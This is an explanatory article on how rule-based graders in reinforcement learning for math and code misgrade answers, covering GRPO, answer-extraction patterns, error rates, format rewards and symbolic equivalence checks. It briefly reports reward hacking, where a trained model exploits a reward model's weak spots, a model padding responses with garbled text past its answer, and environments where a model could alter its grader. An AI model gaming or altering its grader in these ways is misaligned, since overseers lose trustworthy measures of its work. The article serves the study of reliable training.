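# Grading errors in reinforcement learning on math and code: answer extraction, equivalence checks and test harnesses

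## How a program grades a model's answers during training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those marked right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the method as the basis of most open reasoning models.

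The program that marks a model's answers is the grader, which many papers call a verifier. It makes mistakes, and may mark 0.5 wrong because the stored answer is 1/2, or mark code right when it breaks on inputs the tests don't cover. The training algorithm has no other information about whether an answer is correct, so the model gets better at producing whatever the grader marks right.

### From a prompt to an update

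A training step starts from a prompt, say a competition problem. The model samples a group of G responses to it (rollouts), and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares the rollouts with each other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the comparison is a single formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

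Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over all G rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The advantage A_i is how far the rollout's reward is above or below the group's mean, in units of the standard deviation.

If two rollouts in a group of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each rewarded rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each unrewarded one gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage, so mistakenly grading a correct solution 0 can make the whole solution less likely, including its reasoning. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing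 to the update.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps and sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That makes about 5.3 million answers to grade, and people could check at most a sample of the grades.

*DeepSeekMath* scored its GRPO rollouts with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how good a response is, rather than with rules. Later the same year, *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, replaced the reward model with a plain checking function and introduced the name RLVR. It used an older algorithm, PPO, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that factor. *Tulu 3* also tested adding the reward model's score to the checked reward, but results on grade-school word problems were better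 without it.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on math and code. First, over a long training run, the model being trained tends to exploit the reward model's weak spots and get high scores for bad answers, which is called reward hacking. Second, retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the rest of the training process. Rule-based graders looked unlikely to reward wrong answers in this way. They also sometimes fail to reward right answers, but that error seems to have received much less attention at first.

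### One answer on its way through a math grader

A rule-based math grader extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it, and compares it with a stored reference answer. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a typical recent setup, with about 40,000 competition problems, an instruction to put the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and a numeric or symbolic comparison using SymPy, a Python algebra library.

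Suppose the prompt asks for the probability that a fair die shows an even number. The reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`. The model reasons correctly for a few hundred words and ends with `\boxed{0.5}`.

The grader first extracts the answer by finding the last `\boxed{` and taking the text between the braces, here `0.5`. This fails if the response hits its length limit before the box, or if the model writes "the answer is 0.5" without a box. If another box appears later, perhaps around a side remark, the grader takes its contents instead. Other graders use different patterns, which miss other answers. For word problems, *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response, so a response ending "0.5, or 1 in 2" would yield 2.

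Normalisation strips characters that carry no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and a trailing full stop, but it leaves `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` as different strings. The grader may have a rule that rewrites one of these as the other, but a rule written for that specific pair doesn't cover 0.25 and 1/4.

The grade then depends on how the program compares the two strings. A character-by-character match returns 0. A numeric check converts both strings to floating-point numbers and returns 1 because they agree within a tolerance. A symbolic check parses both into expressions, subtracts one from the other, and returns 1 because the difference simplifies to zero. The numeric and symbolic checks both need a parser that can read LaTeX fractions. If the parser throws an error and the surrounding code treats errors as "not equal", the correct answer gets 0.

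Each of these failures produces a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The reward doesn't show which step went wrong, so an engineer who looks only at the reward curve will think the model is somewhat worse at probability than it is.

For code, the grader extracts the program from the response and a harness runs it against a suite of tests, because there is usually no answer string to compare. The reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. In larger tasks, the response is a change to an existing code base, and the harness runs that project's tests. The test suite serves as the reference answer, but it can be wrong in more ways, since it may check too little or require something that the task description doesn't specify.

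### Names for the errors

A false positive is a wrong response that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Calculating the rate of either error requires choosing a denominator, which is where published figures go wrong.

Say a grader marks 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct. It rewards 540 of the correct ones and rejects 60. Of the 400 wrong ones it rewards 20 and rejects 380. Then:

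- The false-negative rate is the share of all correct responses that the grader rejects: 60 of 600, or 10%. Recall is the complement, 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all wrong responses that it rewards: 20 of 400, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of rewarded responses that are correct: 540 of 560, or 96.4%.
- The share of rejections that were correct is 60 of 440, or 13.6%.

The grader may crash or run out of time on some responses and return no verdict. Coverage is the share of responses that do get a verdict. The rest still need a reward during training, commonly 0, so an error rate that leaves them out will be lower than the error rate of the rewards used in training.

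Both error rates describe the grader on a given kind of response. Precision and the share of rejections that were correct also depend on how often the model answers correctly. The table uses the same grader, with error rates of 10% and 5%, and changes only the number of correct responses among 1,000.

| Correct responses | Correct but rejected | All rejections | False-negative rate | Share of rejections that were correct | Precision |
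|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 780 | 10% | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 600 | 60 | 440 | 10% | 13.6% | 96.4% |
| 900 | 90 | 185 | 10% | 48.6% | 99.4% |

With a strong model, nearly half of the answers the grader rejects are correct. The grader has not changed, but the model gives few wrong answers, so correct answers make up a larger share of the rejections.

The best-known case of confusion concerns Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 responses that a common rule-based grader had rejected, had two language models re-examine them, and counted 87,000, or 38.5%, that both judged correct. That is a share of rejections. Their abstract, however, gives the figure as over 38% of "model-generated responses", and a reader could easily take it for a false-negative rate. The true rate must be a good deal lower. They sampled four responses for each of some 250,000 problems, about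 a million in all, so if the other 774,000 all passed and were right, the false-negative rate was around 10%. (Responses without a box are in neither count and would push that up somewhat.)

Two further figures from *TinyV* use different denominators. The grader rejected at least one correct response on 42.1% of the prompts that had any rejection. During training, false negatives averaged about 20% of all rollouts, correct and incorrect, so they must have been a larger share of the correct ones. The training figure comes from 5,000 hard problems, which Xu and colleagues picked partly because few sampled responses had passed. A grader that cannot read the right answer also produces a low pass rate, so this selection probably favored the problems the grader handled worst.

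Precision can also make a grader look better at rejecting wrong responses than it is. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports precision above 99% for three popular rule-based graders. Their average recall is 86%, which the paper correctly restates as a false-negative rate, with 14% of correct responses rejected. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from precision alone. In the bottom row of the table, precision is 99.4% even though one wrong response in twenty earns a reward. The paper measured precision on a strong model's responses, where something like that row may well apply.

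A single number that combines the two error rates is Youden's index, J, an old measure from medical testing:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

J equals the chance that a correct response earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. The grader above has J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, and a perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that rewards everything has a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, so J = 0. J is also 0 for a grader that rewards nothing or flips a coin. When J is negative, wrong responses are more likely to earn the reward than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J as the basis for a theory of training under grading errors.

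J is an average, so it fully describes a grader's errors only if they are random, that is, unrelated to anything in the response except whether it is correct. Many errors are systematic, meaning they depend on a property such as format or a keyword, which the model can learn to produce or avoid. Two graders can both have J = 0.85 even if one makes random errors and the other rejects every answer that contains a unit.

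### Where errors come in, starting with the reference

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop. The stored reference can be wrong or incomplete. Extraction can miss the answer, or the grader can be misconfigured. The checker, test suite or judge can give the wrong verdict. In some environments, the model has enough access to alter the grader. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit in which 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were judged to have tests that reject correct solutions.

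Unlike the other faults, a wrong reference answer can't be fixed by improving the comparison code. It affects the grading of every rollout on its prompt, each time the prompt is used. Correct responses earn 0, and wrong ones earn 1 if they match the reference, which depends on the model. If the stored answer to the die problem is 1/3, a model that sometimes miscounts can produce it, and training then reinforces the miscount. If a copying error has changed the stored answer to 417, probably no rollout will match it, so every reward is 0 and the prompt is wasted. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) formalizes this distinction. An incomplete reference, which lists only one of several valid answers, produces only false negatives.

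Gupta and Joshi collect four figures on how common wrong references are: 16.4% for a set of math labels, 62% for a sample of database-query tasks, 11% for the reference solutions of HumanEval (a set of short Python problems), and about 20% for PRM800K. These figures do not measure the same thing, so their original sources are worth checking.

The PRM800K figure concerns human judgements of single steps in a solution, so it does not apply to stored final answers. *DeepSeekMath* mentions it in passing and cites a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. The HumanEval figure concerns reference programs. Tests determine the grade, but a faulty reference program does harm when someone uses it to compute the expected outputs of new tests.

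The 16.4% is the share of labels that turned out to be right in a dataset meant to contain only wrong ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted wrong references so they could study the effect of training on them. They took a set that earlier researchers had built from a model's failed answers, checked 20 examples, and found that 8 were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and removed the 16.4% of the set whose labels matched, which left 12,769 problems. The original reference was incomplete in 9.0% of the set, and equivalence checks had missed a match in the other 7.4%. Even the 9.0% probably overestimates how often references are incomplete in the underlying problems, because the set contains only those where the model's answer had already failed to match.

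Zhu and Kang regard errors in the grading code as "often fixable engineering issues" and wrong annotations as the lasting bottleneck. In their own count, however, the two seem closer, at 9.0 against 7.4.

Their 62% figure is better supported for the tasks it covers. One author proposed corrections for a set of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, a second author checked them, and 372 tasks needed correcting. But BIRD's reference answers are whole queries, often for ambiguous questions, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for short numerical answers.

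None of these four audits gives a good estimate of how many final answers are wrong in an ordinary math training set, and other audits help only a little. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, reports that its data contained bad answer keys and that a strong model was used to solve every question. The solver agreed with about 80% of the keys on one attempt and a further 4% when given four more attempts. The other 16% includes both wrong keys and questions that were too hard for the solver. Some wrong keys will also have passed, since agreement on any one attempt was enough. In medicine, where the reference answer often depends on several steps of extraction and calculation, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 279 of 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as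 likely errors. The causes included a confusion of hemoglobin with albumin and a scoring formula that counted one item twice.

Benchmarks, like training sets, contain label errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found such errors throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems after the labels were corrected, and the label errors had helped to hide these failures.

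## Finding the final answer in a response

A correct reference answer is useful only if the grader compares it with the right part of the response. A response can contain thousands of words and dozens of numbers, so the prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed format. The grader then searches for that format, usually with a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings).

### The format in the prompt

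Most math graders look for the final answer in one of four formats. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, ends its worked solutions with four hash signs and a number, and graders built for it often search the model's response for the same pattern. For competition problems, the answer usually goes inside `\boxed{}`. The prompts in DAPO-Math-17k, a math training set, specify a last line of the form "Answer: X". The fourth format, which DeepSeek-R1 used, puts the answer between a pair of tags.

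Models are better at writing some of these formats than others, although a program can read any of them about equally well. *R³L* (2026) compares boxes with tags on four models before any further training. On GSM8K, two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with tags, because their earlier training had used boxes heavily. On most other benchmarks the difference was under 2 points. Llama-3.2-3B scored nearly the same either way, and Qwen3-4B did better with tags on several benchmarks.

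In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues compared prompts asking for a boxed answer with prompts asking for an "Answer:" line, using four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems, the smallest model scored 81.0% with the box prompt and 39.1% with the "Answer:" prompt. Part of the drop came from extraction failures. Across all their benchmarks, 18.1% of the smallest model's responses had the correct answer in a box, where the "Answer:" pattern didn't find it. This share fell with model size, to 2.7% for the largest model.

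Even with those responses counted as correct, accuracy was well below that of the boxed condition. Sang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction itself makes the models reason worse. It may, but the boxed answers were checked with an equivalence function and the "Answer:" lines with exact string matching, so some of the apparent loss in reasoning could come from correct answers marked wrong because of their notation.

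It seems safest to ask for the format the model already uses, or to accept that format as well as the requested one.

### Patterns and the responses that defeat them

The first pattern in the table below comes from a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The next two are common attempts to fix it. The "Answer:" pattern comes from a grader in NVIDIA's training library (*Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, 2025), and the last two come from XTuner, another training library.

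| Pattern | Response that defeats it | What the grader extracts |
|---|---|---|
| `\\boxed\{([^{}]+)\}` | `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | nothing |
| `\\boxed\{(.*?)\}` | `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | `\frac{1` |
| `\\boxed\{(.*)\}` | `\boxed{6}, not \boxed{12}` | `6}, not \boxed{12` |
| `(?i)Answer\s*:\s*([^\n]+)` | `**Answer:** 42` | `** 42` |
| `#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)` | `#### $42` | nothing |
| `(\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, last match | `She has 42 apples, all red` | `,` |

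The textbook pattern allows no braces inside the box, so it can't match fractions written like `\frac{1}{2}`. If the final answer is such a fraction and the response boxed an intermediate result of 3 earlier, the function returns 3, because that is the last box the pattern matches. The second pattern stops at the first closing brace, and the third stops at the last one on the line.

The usual remedy is to count braces instead of using a regular expression. The code finds `\boxed{`, sets a counter to 1, adds 1 at each opening brace, subtracts 1 at each closing brace, and stops when the counter reaches 0. NVIDIA's grader reads boxes this way. It handles nested fractions correctly, but it also counts escaped braces. LaTeX can open a piecewise formula with `\left\{` and close it with the invisible `\right.`, so a complete and correct box may contain one more opening brace than closing braces.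 The counter then never returns to 0, and the function returns nothing.

The "Answer:" pattern takes everything up to the end of the line, so its main problem is trailing text. NVIDIA's code cleans up the captured text by deleting spaces, dollar signs and a list of words such as "inches", "students" and "dollars". The list doesn't include "apples", so "Answer: 42 apples" fails against a reference of 42. "Answer: 42." also fails because of the full stop, but "Answer: $42$." passes because the code discards anything outside the LaTeX dollar signs.

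XTuner's strict mode, which looks for hash signs, has the same weakness. It extracts `42.` from "#### 42.", and the exact comparison that follows rejects it. The code also strips dollar signs from the captured text, but this has no effect because the pattern cannot capture them. The flexible mode takes the last number anywhere in the response, but its pattern also matches a lone comma. It also extracts `42.` from "The total is 42.", so it fails on one of the most common ways to end a word problem.

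### Where to search and which match to take

NVIDIA and XTuner both search only the last 300 characters of the response, mainly for speed. According to a comment in NVIDIA's code, the limit was chosen because the longest answer in MATH-500 has 159 characters. But the window also has to hold any text after the answer. If a model writes "Answer: 42" and then spends more than 300 characters checking its result, the search misses the answer. NVIDIA's optional strict mode for boxes searches only the last 100 characters, which is too few to hold the 159-character answer.

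Reasoning models write a long thinking block before their reply, and it often contains trial answers. In its published evaluation method, Liquid AI removes the thinking block before looking for a box. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a training recipe for models that handle images and text, counts a box only if it comes after the thinking block. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes stripping the formatting tags and then taking the last box. If the code leaves the text between the tags, a box from the reasoning will count whenever the reply has none.

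When a response contains several matches, most graders take the last one, on the reasonable assumption that a model finishes with its answer. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* includes a real solution for which this rule fails. The problem uses a box as the symbol for "number of divisors", so the solution contains many boxes, the last of which holds 12. The correct answer is 6, which is deliberately left unboxed. A more common failure involves equations with two roots. If the model writes `\boxed{2}` and `\boxed{-2}`, the grader compares only −2 with a reference that lists both roots.

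Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on small budgets, recommends against choosing between multiple boxes. Verma's extractor returns nothing unless the response contains exactly one box. *M3OPD-Reasoner* also requires exactly one but counts only boxes after the thinking block, so a model that boxes a trial answer while thinking can still get credit for a clear reply. Both versions reject the two roots above, as well as a response that offers several boxed guesses.

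*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) puts several questions in one prompt, which makes the final answers harder to find. The grader first looks for numbered answers under numbered headings. As a last resort, it collects all the boxed answers and assigns them to the problems in order. This recovers answers from about 1% of responses that would otherwise yield none, but if a response also boxes an intermediate result, every answer after it shifts by one place.

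Many projects use Math-Verify, an open-source grading library from Hugging Face, for these choices. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the library tries patterns from the most specific to the most general and, within each pattern, starts with the last match. By default it returns the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression. If it can't parse the last box, it can therefore grade an earlier one.

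*Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) ranks the patterns. A capitalised "Final answer is 3." comes first, boxes and other "final answer" phrases are tied for second, and "answer: 3" and then "answer is 3" come after them. Extracting a number that has no such phrase is riskier, but a manual check of every item found no case where the library extracted the wrong number.

By default, Math-Verify recognises only numbers and arithmetic outside LaTeX, so it finds nothing in "Answer: Evelyn" or "Answer: B". *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) adds a second pass that takes the text after "Answer:", wraps it in a box and runs the library again, which recovered 3.2% of the responses of one model trained to be concise. A response passes if either run finds the correct answer. This is reasonable for scoring a fixed set of outputs, but as a training reward it would give the model two guesses,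 one in the box and one on the answer line.

Code answers go in a fenced block, much as math answers go in a box. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from Mistral, requires at least one block labelled with the programming language in the part of the response after the thinking. Because this rule allows several blocks, the grader still needs a way to choose what to run when a response contains a program followed by an example of how to call it.

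### When nothing matches

An unreadable response usually earns 0, like a wrong answer, but the two should be logged separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small models, sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures and hard failures such as crashes, and counts the last three as incorrect. For an unreadable response, NVIDIA's grader records "[INVALID]" as the extracted answer, which never matches a reference and is easy to count later.

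Often the response contains no final answer to extract. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* extracts an answer from 99.2% of responses, and most of the rest ran out of tokens before the last box. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that most extraction failures on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes, were missing boxes rather than boxes the parser couldn't read. Verma's first run on an arithmetic puzzle had a limit of 256 tokens, and every response hit it, so no change to the extraction pattern would have helped. When the limit was 1,024, about 3% of responses hit it.

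A fallback rule can make a truncated response look like a wrong answer. Verma evaluated a Qwen3 model with a limit of 512 tokens, and the model used them all on thinking before it reached its boxed answer. The grader then applied a looser pattern and extracted an intermediate number from the unfinished reasoning. The log showed wrong answers, and the model looked broken. With thinking turned off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and only boxed answers accepted, the model scored 90.5%. The base model scored 89.5% under the same conditions, and Verma attributes the difference to noise on 200 samples.

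A high extraction rate is weak evidence that extraction works. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports that under 0.1% of GSM8K responses were unparseable. Its extractor looks for hash signs, then a box, then "the answer is", then the last standalone number. Almost any response to a word problem contains a number, so the last step nearly always returns something. The paper also reports how often the answers from each step were correct, which is more useful.

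### Strict and lenient extraction

A strict extractor accepts only the requested format, while a lenient one tries other patterns if it doesn't find that format. These fallbacks run only on responses that would otherwise get 0, so they can only add rewards, and some of those will go to wrong answers.

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) describes a case where the correct answer is 2 and the model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The extractor picks out the 2 and marks the response correct, although the model's answer is 9. This happened only a handful of times across all the models in the study. The error occurs only when a stray number matches the reference answer, which should be more likely for word problems with small whole-number answers than for competition problems.

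Strict extraction has caused far more harm, at least in evaluation. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the largest case, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Its math section used 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The prompt included five worked examples, and the model had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it to an expression with SymPy, and compared it with the reference.

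Many models solved the problem but didn't end with the sentence the grader required. The grader extracted nothing from "So it's \frac{1}{9}", or from a response that ended with `\boxed{5}` cars. Other answers failed at a later stage, where the grader read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, couldn't parse intervals, matrices or "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models rose by nearly 90 points on those subsets, so the old grader must have rejected almost all their correct answers. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Hugging Face had started investigating because their original scores looked suspiciously low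 next to Alibaba's own figures. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually box their answers, and the old grader couldn't read boxed answers.

The top 20 in math changed almost completely, and NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the front. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down gained 200 places or more.

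Extraction accounts for only part of the 4.66-point rise, because the new library also parses and compares answers differently. Hugging Face attributes the algebra gains mainly to better handling of sets and matrices. For the DeepSeek models, extraction was clearly the main cause. The post does not report how many wrong answers the new grader accepts, so a small part of the rise could come from false positives.

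*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, first posted November 2024, revised April 2025) better isolates the effect of extraction. The team started with the same closing sentence on MATH, but models often left it out, even with worked examples in the prompt. They added two fallbacks, which extracted the last answer in a bracketed form or the text between the last two dollar signs. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points, but the paper gives no average.

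The dollar-sign rule fails easily. For example, it extracts the words "or about" from a response that ends "so $n=4$, or about \$5 each". Lambert and colleagues nevertheless used the same extraction logic to compute the training reward on MATH.

These results date from November 2024 and February 2025, and come from models that often failed to copy a format from examples. Newer models probably do better, though the Qwen3 figures from Sang and colleagues suggest that small ones still revert to a box. Some evaluators choose to remain strict, such as Epoch AI, a research group. On its version of the hardest MATH problems, it gives no points unless the answer has the form "ANSWER: X", and it tells the model in the prompt that a box isn't necessary.

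A strict rule about answer format is better suited to training than to evaluation. In an evaluation, the model can't learn from the grader, so the rule tests instruction following as well as mathematics. During training, the model learns the format along with the mathematics, and it gains nothing from scattering possible answers through the response. The rule causes difficulty early in training, before the model has learned the format.

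### A separate format reward or a condition

Rewards can teach a model the answer format in two ways. The grader can give a small reward for a readable answer and a larger one for a correct answer, and add them up. Or it can require the format, so a response in the wrong format gets no reward, even if its answer is correct.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) has no format reward. It gives 1 for a correct answer between the tags and 0 for everything else, so the tags are in effect required. The documentation of verl, another training library, describes a GSM8K grader that gives 0.1 for a wrong answer after the hash signs. *M3OPD-Reasoner* weights correctness at 0.9 and format at 0.1, but counts correctness only if the format is fully valid. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds 0.3 for an extractable answer and 0.2 if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore".

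| Grader | Correct, in format | Wrong, in format | Correct, not in format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| verl | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *M3OPD-Reasoner* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column is for responses with two boxes instead of one for *M3OPD-Reasoner*, and for responses with no extractable answer for the textbook. All of the textbook's rows are for responses that contain a "Therefore". In three of the four schemes, a wrong answer in the right format earns more than a correct answer in the wrong format.

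Verma warns that with a separate format reward, a model may learn only the format if the problems are too hard for it but the format is easy. The total reward then rises while accuracy stays at zero, which people regularly report online as a suspected bug. Verma's solution is to multiply the format and correctness rewards instead of adding them, so that the model earns a reward for format only when the answer is correct.

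*Structure Over Scale* takes a milder precaution and caps its format bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for a correct answer. In GRPO, the cap matters only in groups that contain at least one correct answer. In other groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. For example, if none of eight rollouts is correct and two earn 0.1 for format, those two get an advantage of about +1.73, the same as two correct answers in an otherwise wrong group.

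However, a format reward can get training started. If only correct, readable answers earn a reward, a group without one contributes nothing to the update. Verma avoids this problem by first training the model on worked solutions that use the format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* found that a well-designed prompt was enough. Its base model often produced the tags before reinforcement learning, and training with the correctness reward alone quickly made it use them more consistently.

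Penalizing format errors is riskier. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained several base models directly with reinforcement learning and tested a reward of −1 for responses without the required format. Many of those responses contained correct reasoning, which the penalty discouraged. Responses from Llama 3.1-8B quickly grew longer without getting better. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start but still did worse later in training. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an answer that the grader can't parse only 0.5 less than a wrong one, with rewards of 2.0 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2.0 for an unparseable one.

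In *Magistral*, a response without the right tags, box or code block gets 0 and no further grading. A response in the right format gets 0.1 and goes on to the correctness check.

A format rule may also have to cover what comes after the answer, since an extractor that takes the last box ignores any text after it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, and a rule that only required a thinking block let the model add endless garbled text after its answer. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule, requiring the response to end immediately after a closing answer tag, stopped this. For the same purpose, Lambert and colleagues applied a penalty of 10 to any response that didn't end properly within the length limit.

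*PrAg-PO* (2026) tried to prevent the same kind of gibberish by allowing fewer than 70 characters after the last box, and training collapsed early. Simple additive format rewards often worked best in its experiments. The models and training setups differ too much to say why the rule in *Ring-Zero* helped and this limit hurt. One possible reason is that an ordinary closing sentence easily exceeds 70 characters, so the limit also penalised good responses, whereas the *Ring-Zero* rule didn't restrict what the model wrote before the closing tag.

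## Deciding whether two mathematical answers are equal

After extraction, the grader has two short strings, the model's answer and the reference, and must decide whether they mean the same thing. It can compare them as text, as numbers or as algebraic expressions. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing graders, recommends the simplest method that accepts every valid answer. Text comparison is enough for a multiple-choice letter. Competition problems can also have answers like $\frac{p-q}{2}$ or $(-\infty,0)\cup(0,\infty)$, so most math grading libraries combine all three methods.

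### Text, numbers and expressions

String comparison rewrites both answers into a standard form and tests whether the results are identical. According to verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, the library has a separate reward function for each dataset, and its scorer for the DAPO problems uses string comparison. NVIDIA's adaptation of that scorer deletes spaces and units, keeps only what follows the last equals sign, completes shorthand such as `\frac12`, and removes commas from whole numbers. It therefore accepts `x = \frac12` when the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, but rejects `0.5`.

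The rewriting can also introduce errors. One rule deletes the English article "a" and the space after it. This turns the answer `a + b` into `+b`, which doesn't match a reference of `a+b`. Another rule removes the bar from a repeating decimal, so 0.3 matches $0.\overline{3}$, which is one third.

Numeric comparison needs a tolerance because computers store most decimals only approximately, and because models and answer keys round. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 0.33333 as equal to 0.3333333, but it also accepts 10,001 as equal to 10,000, which is a mistake in any counting problem.

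Symbolic comparison can test whether two expressions are equal by simplifying their difference. The SymPy tutorial uses the example of $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$, which are equal because their difference simplifies to 0. If the second expression is $x^2-2x+1$, the difference simplifies to $4x$, so the expressions are not equal.

This method wrongly rejects $\sqrt{x}\sqrt{y}$ when the reference answer is $\sqrt{xy}$ and the problem is about positive numbers. SymPy treats variables as complex numbers by default, and the two expressions differ when x and y are both −1. The problem statement rules out negative values, but the grader receives only the answers.

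Decimals inside an expression cause grading errors too. Hugging Face reports that its old leaderboard grader treated $7\sqrt{1/2}$ and $7\sqrt{0.5}$ as different because it had no numerical evaluation as a fallback.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to MATH-500 with the DAPO string comparison, extended to read boxed answers, and with Math-Verify, which compares answers symbolically. The string comparison marked 78.2% correct and Math-Verify marked 96.4%. For Qwen3-14B, the gap was 22.8 points. The post attributes both gaps to symbolic equivalence, but the two graders also extract answers differently, which may explain part of the difference.

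### Why simplification needs a time limit

No program can decide for every expression whether it equals zero. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968 for expressions built from rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero only when x is an integer, so an expression can encode whether an equation has integer solutions. No algorithm can answer that question for all equations.

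Few exam answers come near this limit. A program can always tell whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. But SymPy's `simplify` function is a collection of rewriting strategies that aren't guaranteed to reduce an expression equal to zero to 0, or to finish in reasonable time. The parser can also hang before simplification starts, for example if a model answers $10^{10^{10}}$ and SymPy tries to write out its ten billion digits.

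SymPy has a second test, `equals`, which evaluates both expressions at random points. A clear difference at one point shows that the expressions are unequal, while agreement at several points is strong evidence that they are equal. According to SymPy's *Development Tips*, `equals(0)` returns `None` if it can't decide. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so a grader that relies on this test alone will count an undecided pair as unequal.

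Graders therefore limit how long a comparison can run and usually count a timeout as a rejection. The limit is 5 seconds in the batch version of dart-math, HKUST NLP's evaluation library, and 30 seconds in CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify.

OpenAI's grader for PRM800K also avoids checking expressions that might take too long. In the version that cobi-inc's *Math Grader* documents, the grader passes an expression to SymPy only if it has at most two unknown letters. It therefore rejects c + b + a when the reference answer is a + b + c. The code counts letters rather than variables and makes exceptions only for "sqrt" and "frac", so sin x counts as four unknown letters and isn't passed to SymPy.

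### A cascade and its tolerance

A cascade runs the cheap comparisons first and the expensive one last. Without the code for special cases, it looks like this:

```python
def equal(answer, reference):
    a, r = normalise(answer), normalise(reference)
    if a == r:
        return True
    if is_number(a) and is_number(r):
        return isclose(float(a), float(r), rel_tol=1e-4)
    return simplify(parse(a) - parse(r)) == 0
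```

The answer 0.5 to the die problem fails the text comparison with `\frac{1}{2}`. The grader then skips the numeric test, because Python can't convert a LaTeX fraction directly to a float, and the answer passes the symbolic test. The grader never runs the symbolic test on two plain numbers, so if their text differs, they match only if they are within the numeric tolerance.

Python's `isclose` function, when given only a relative tolerance τ, accepts an answer a for a reference r if

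$$|a - r| \le \tau \cdot \max(|a|, |r|)$$

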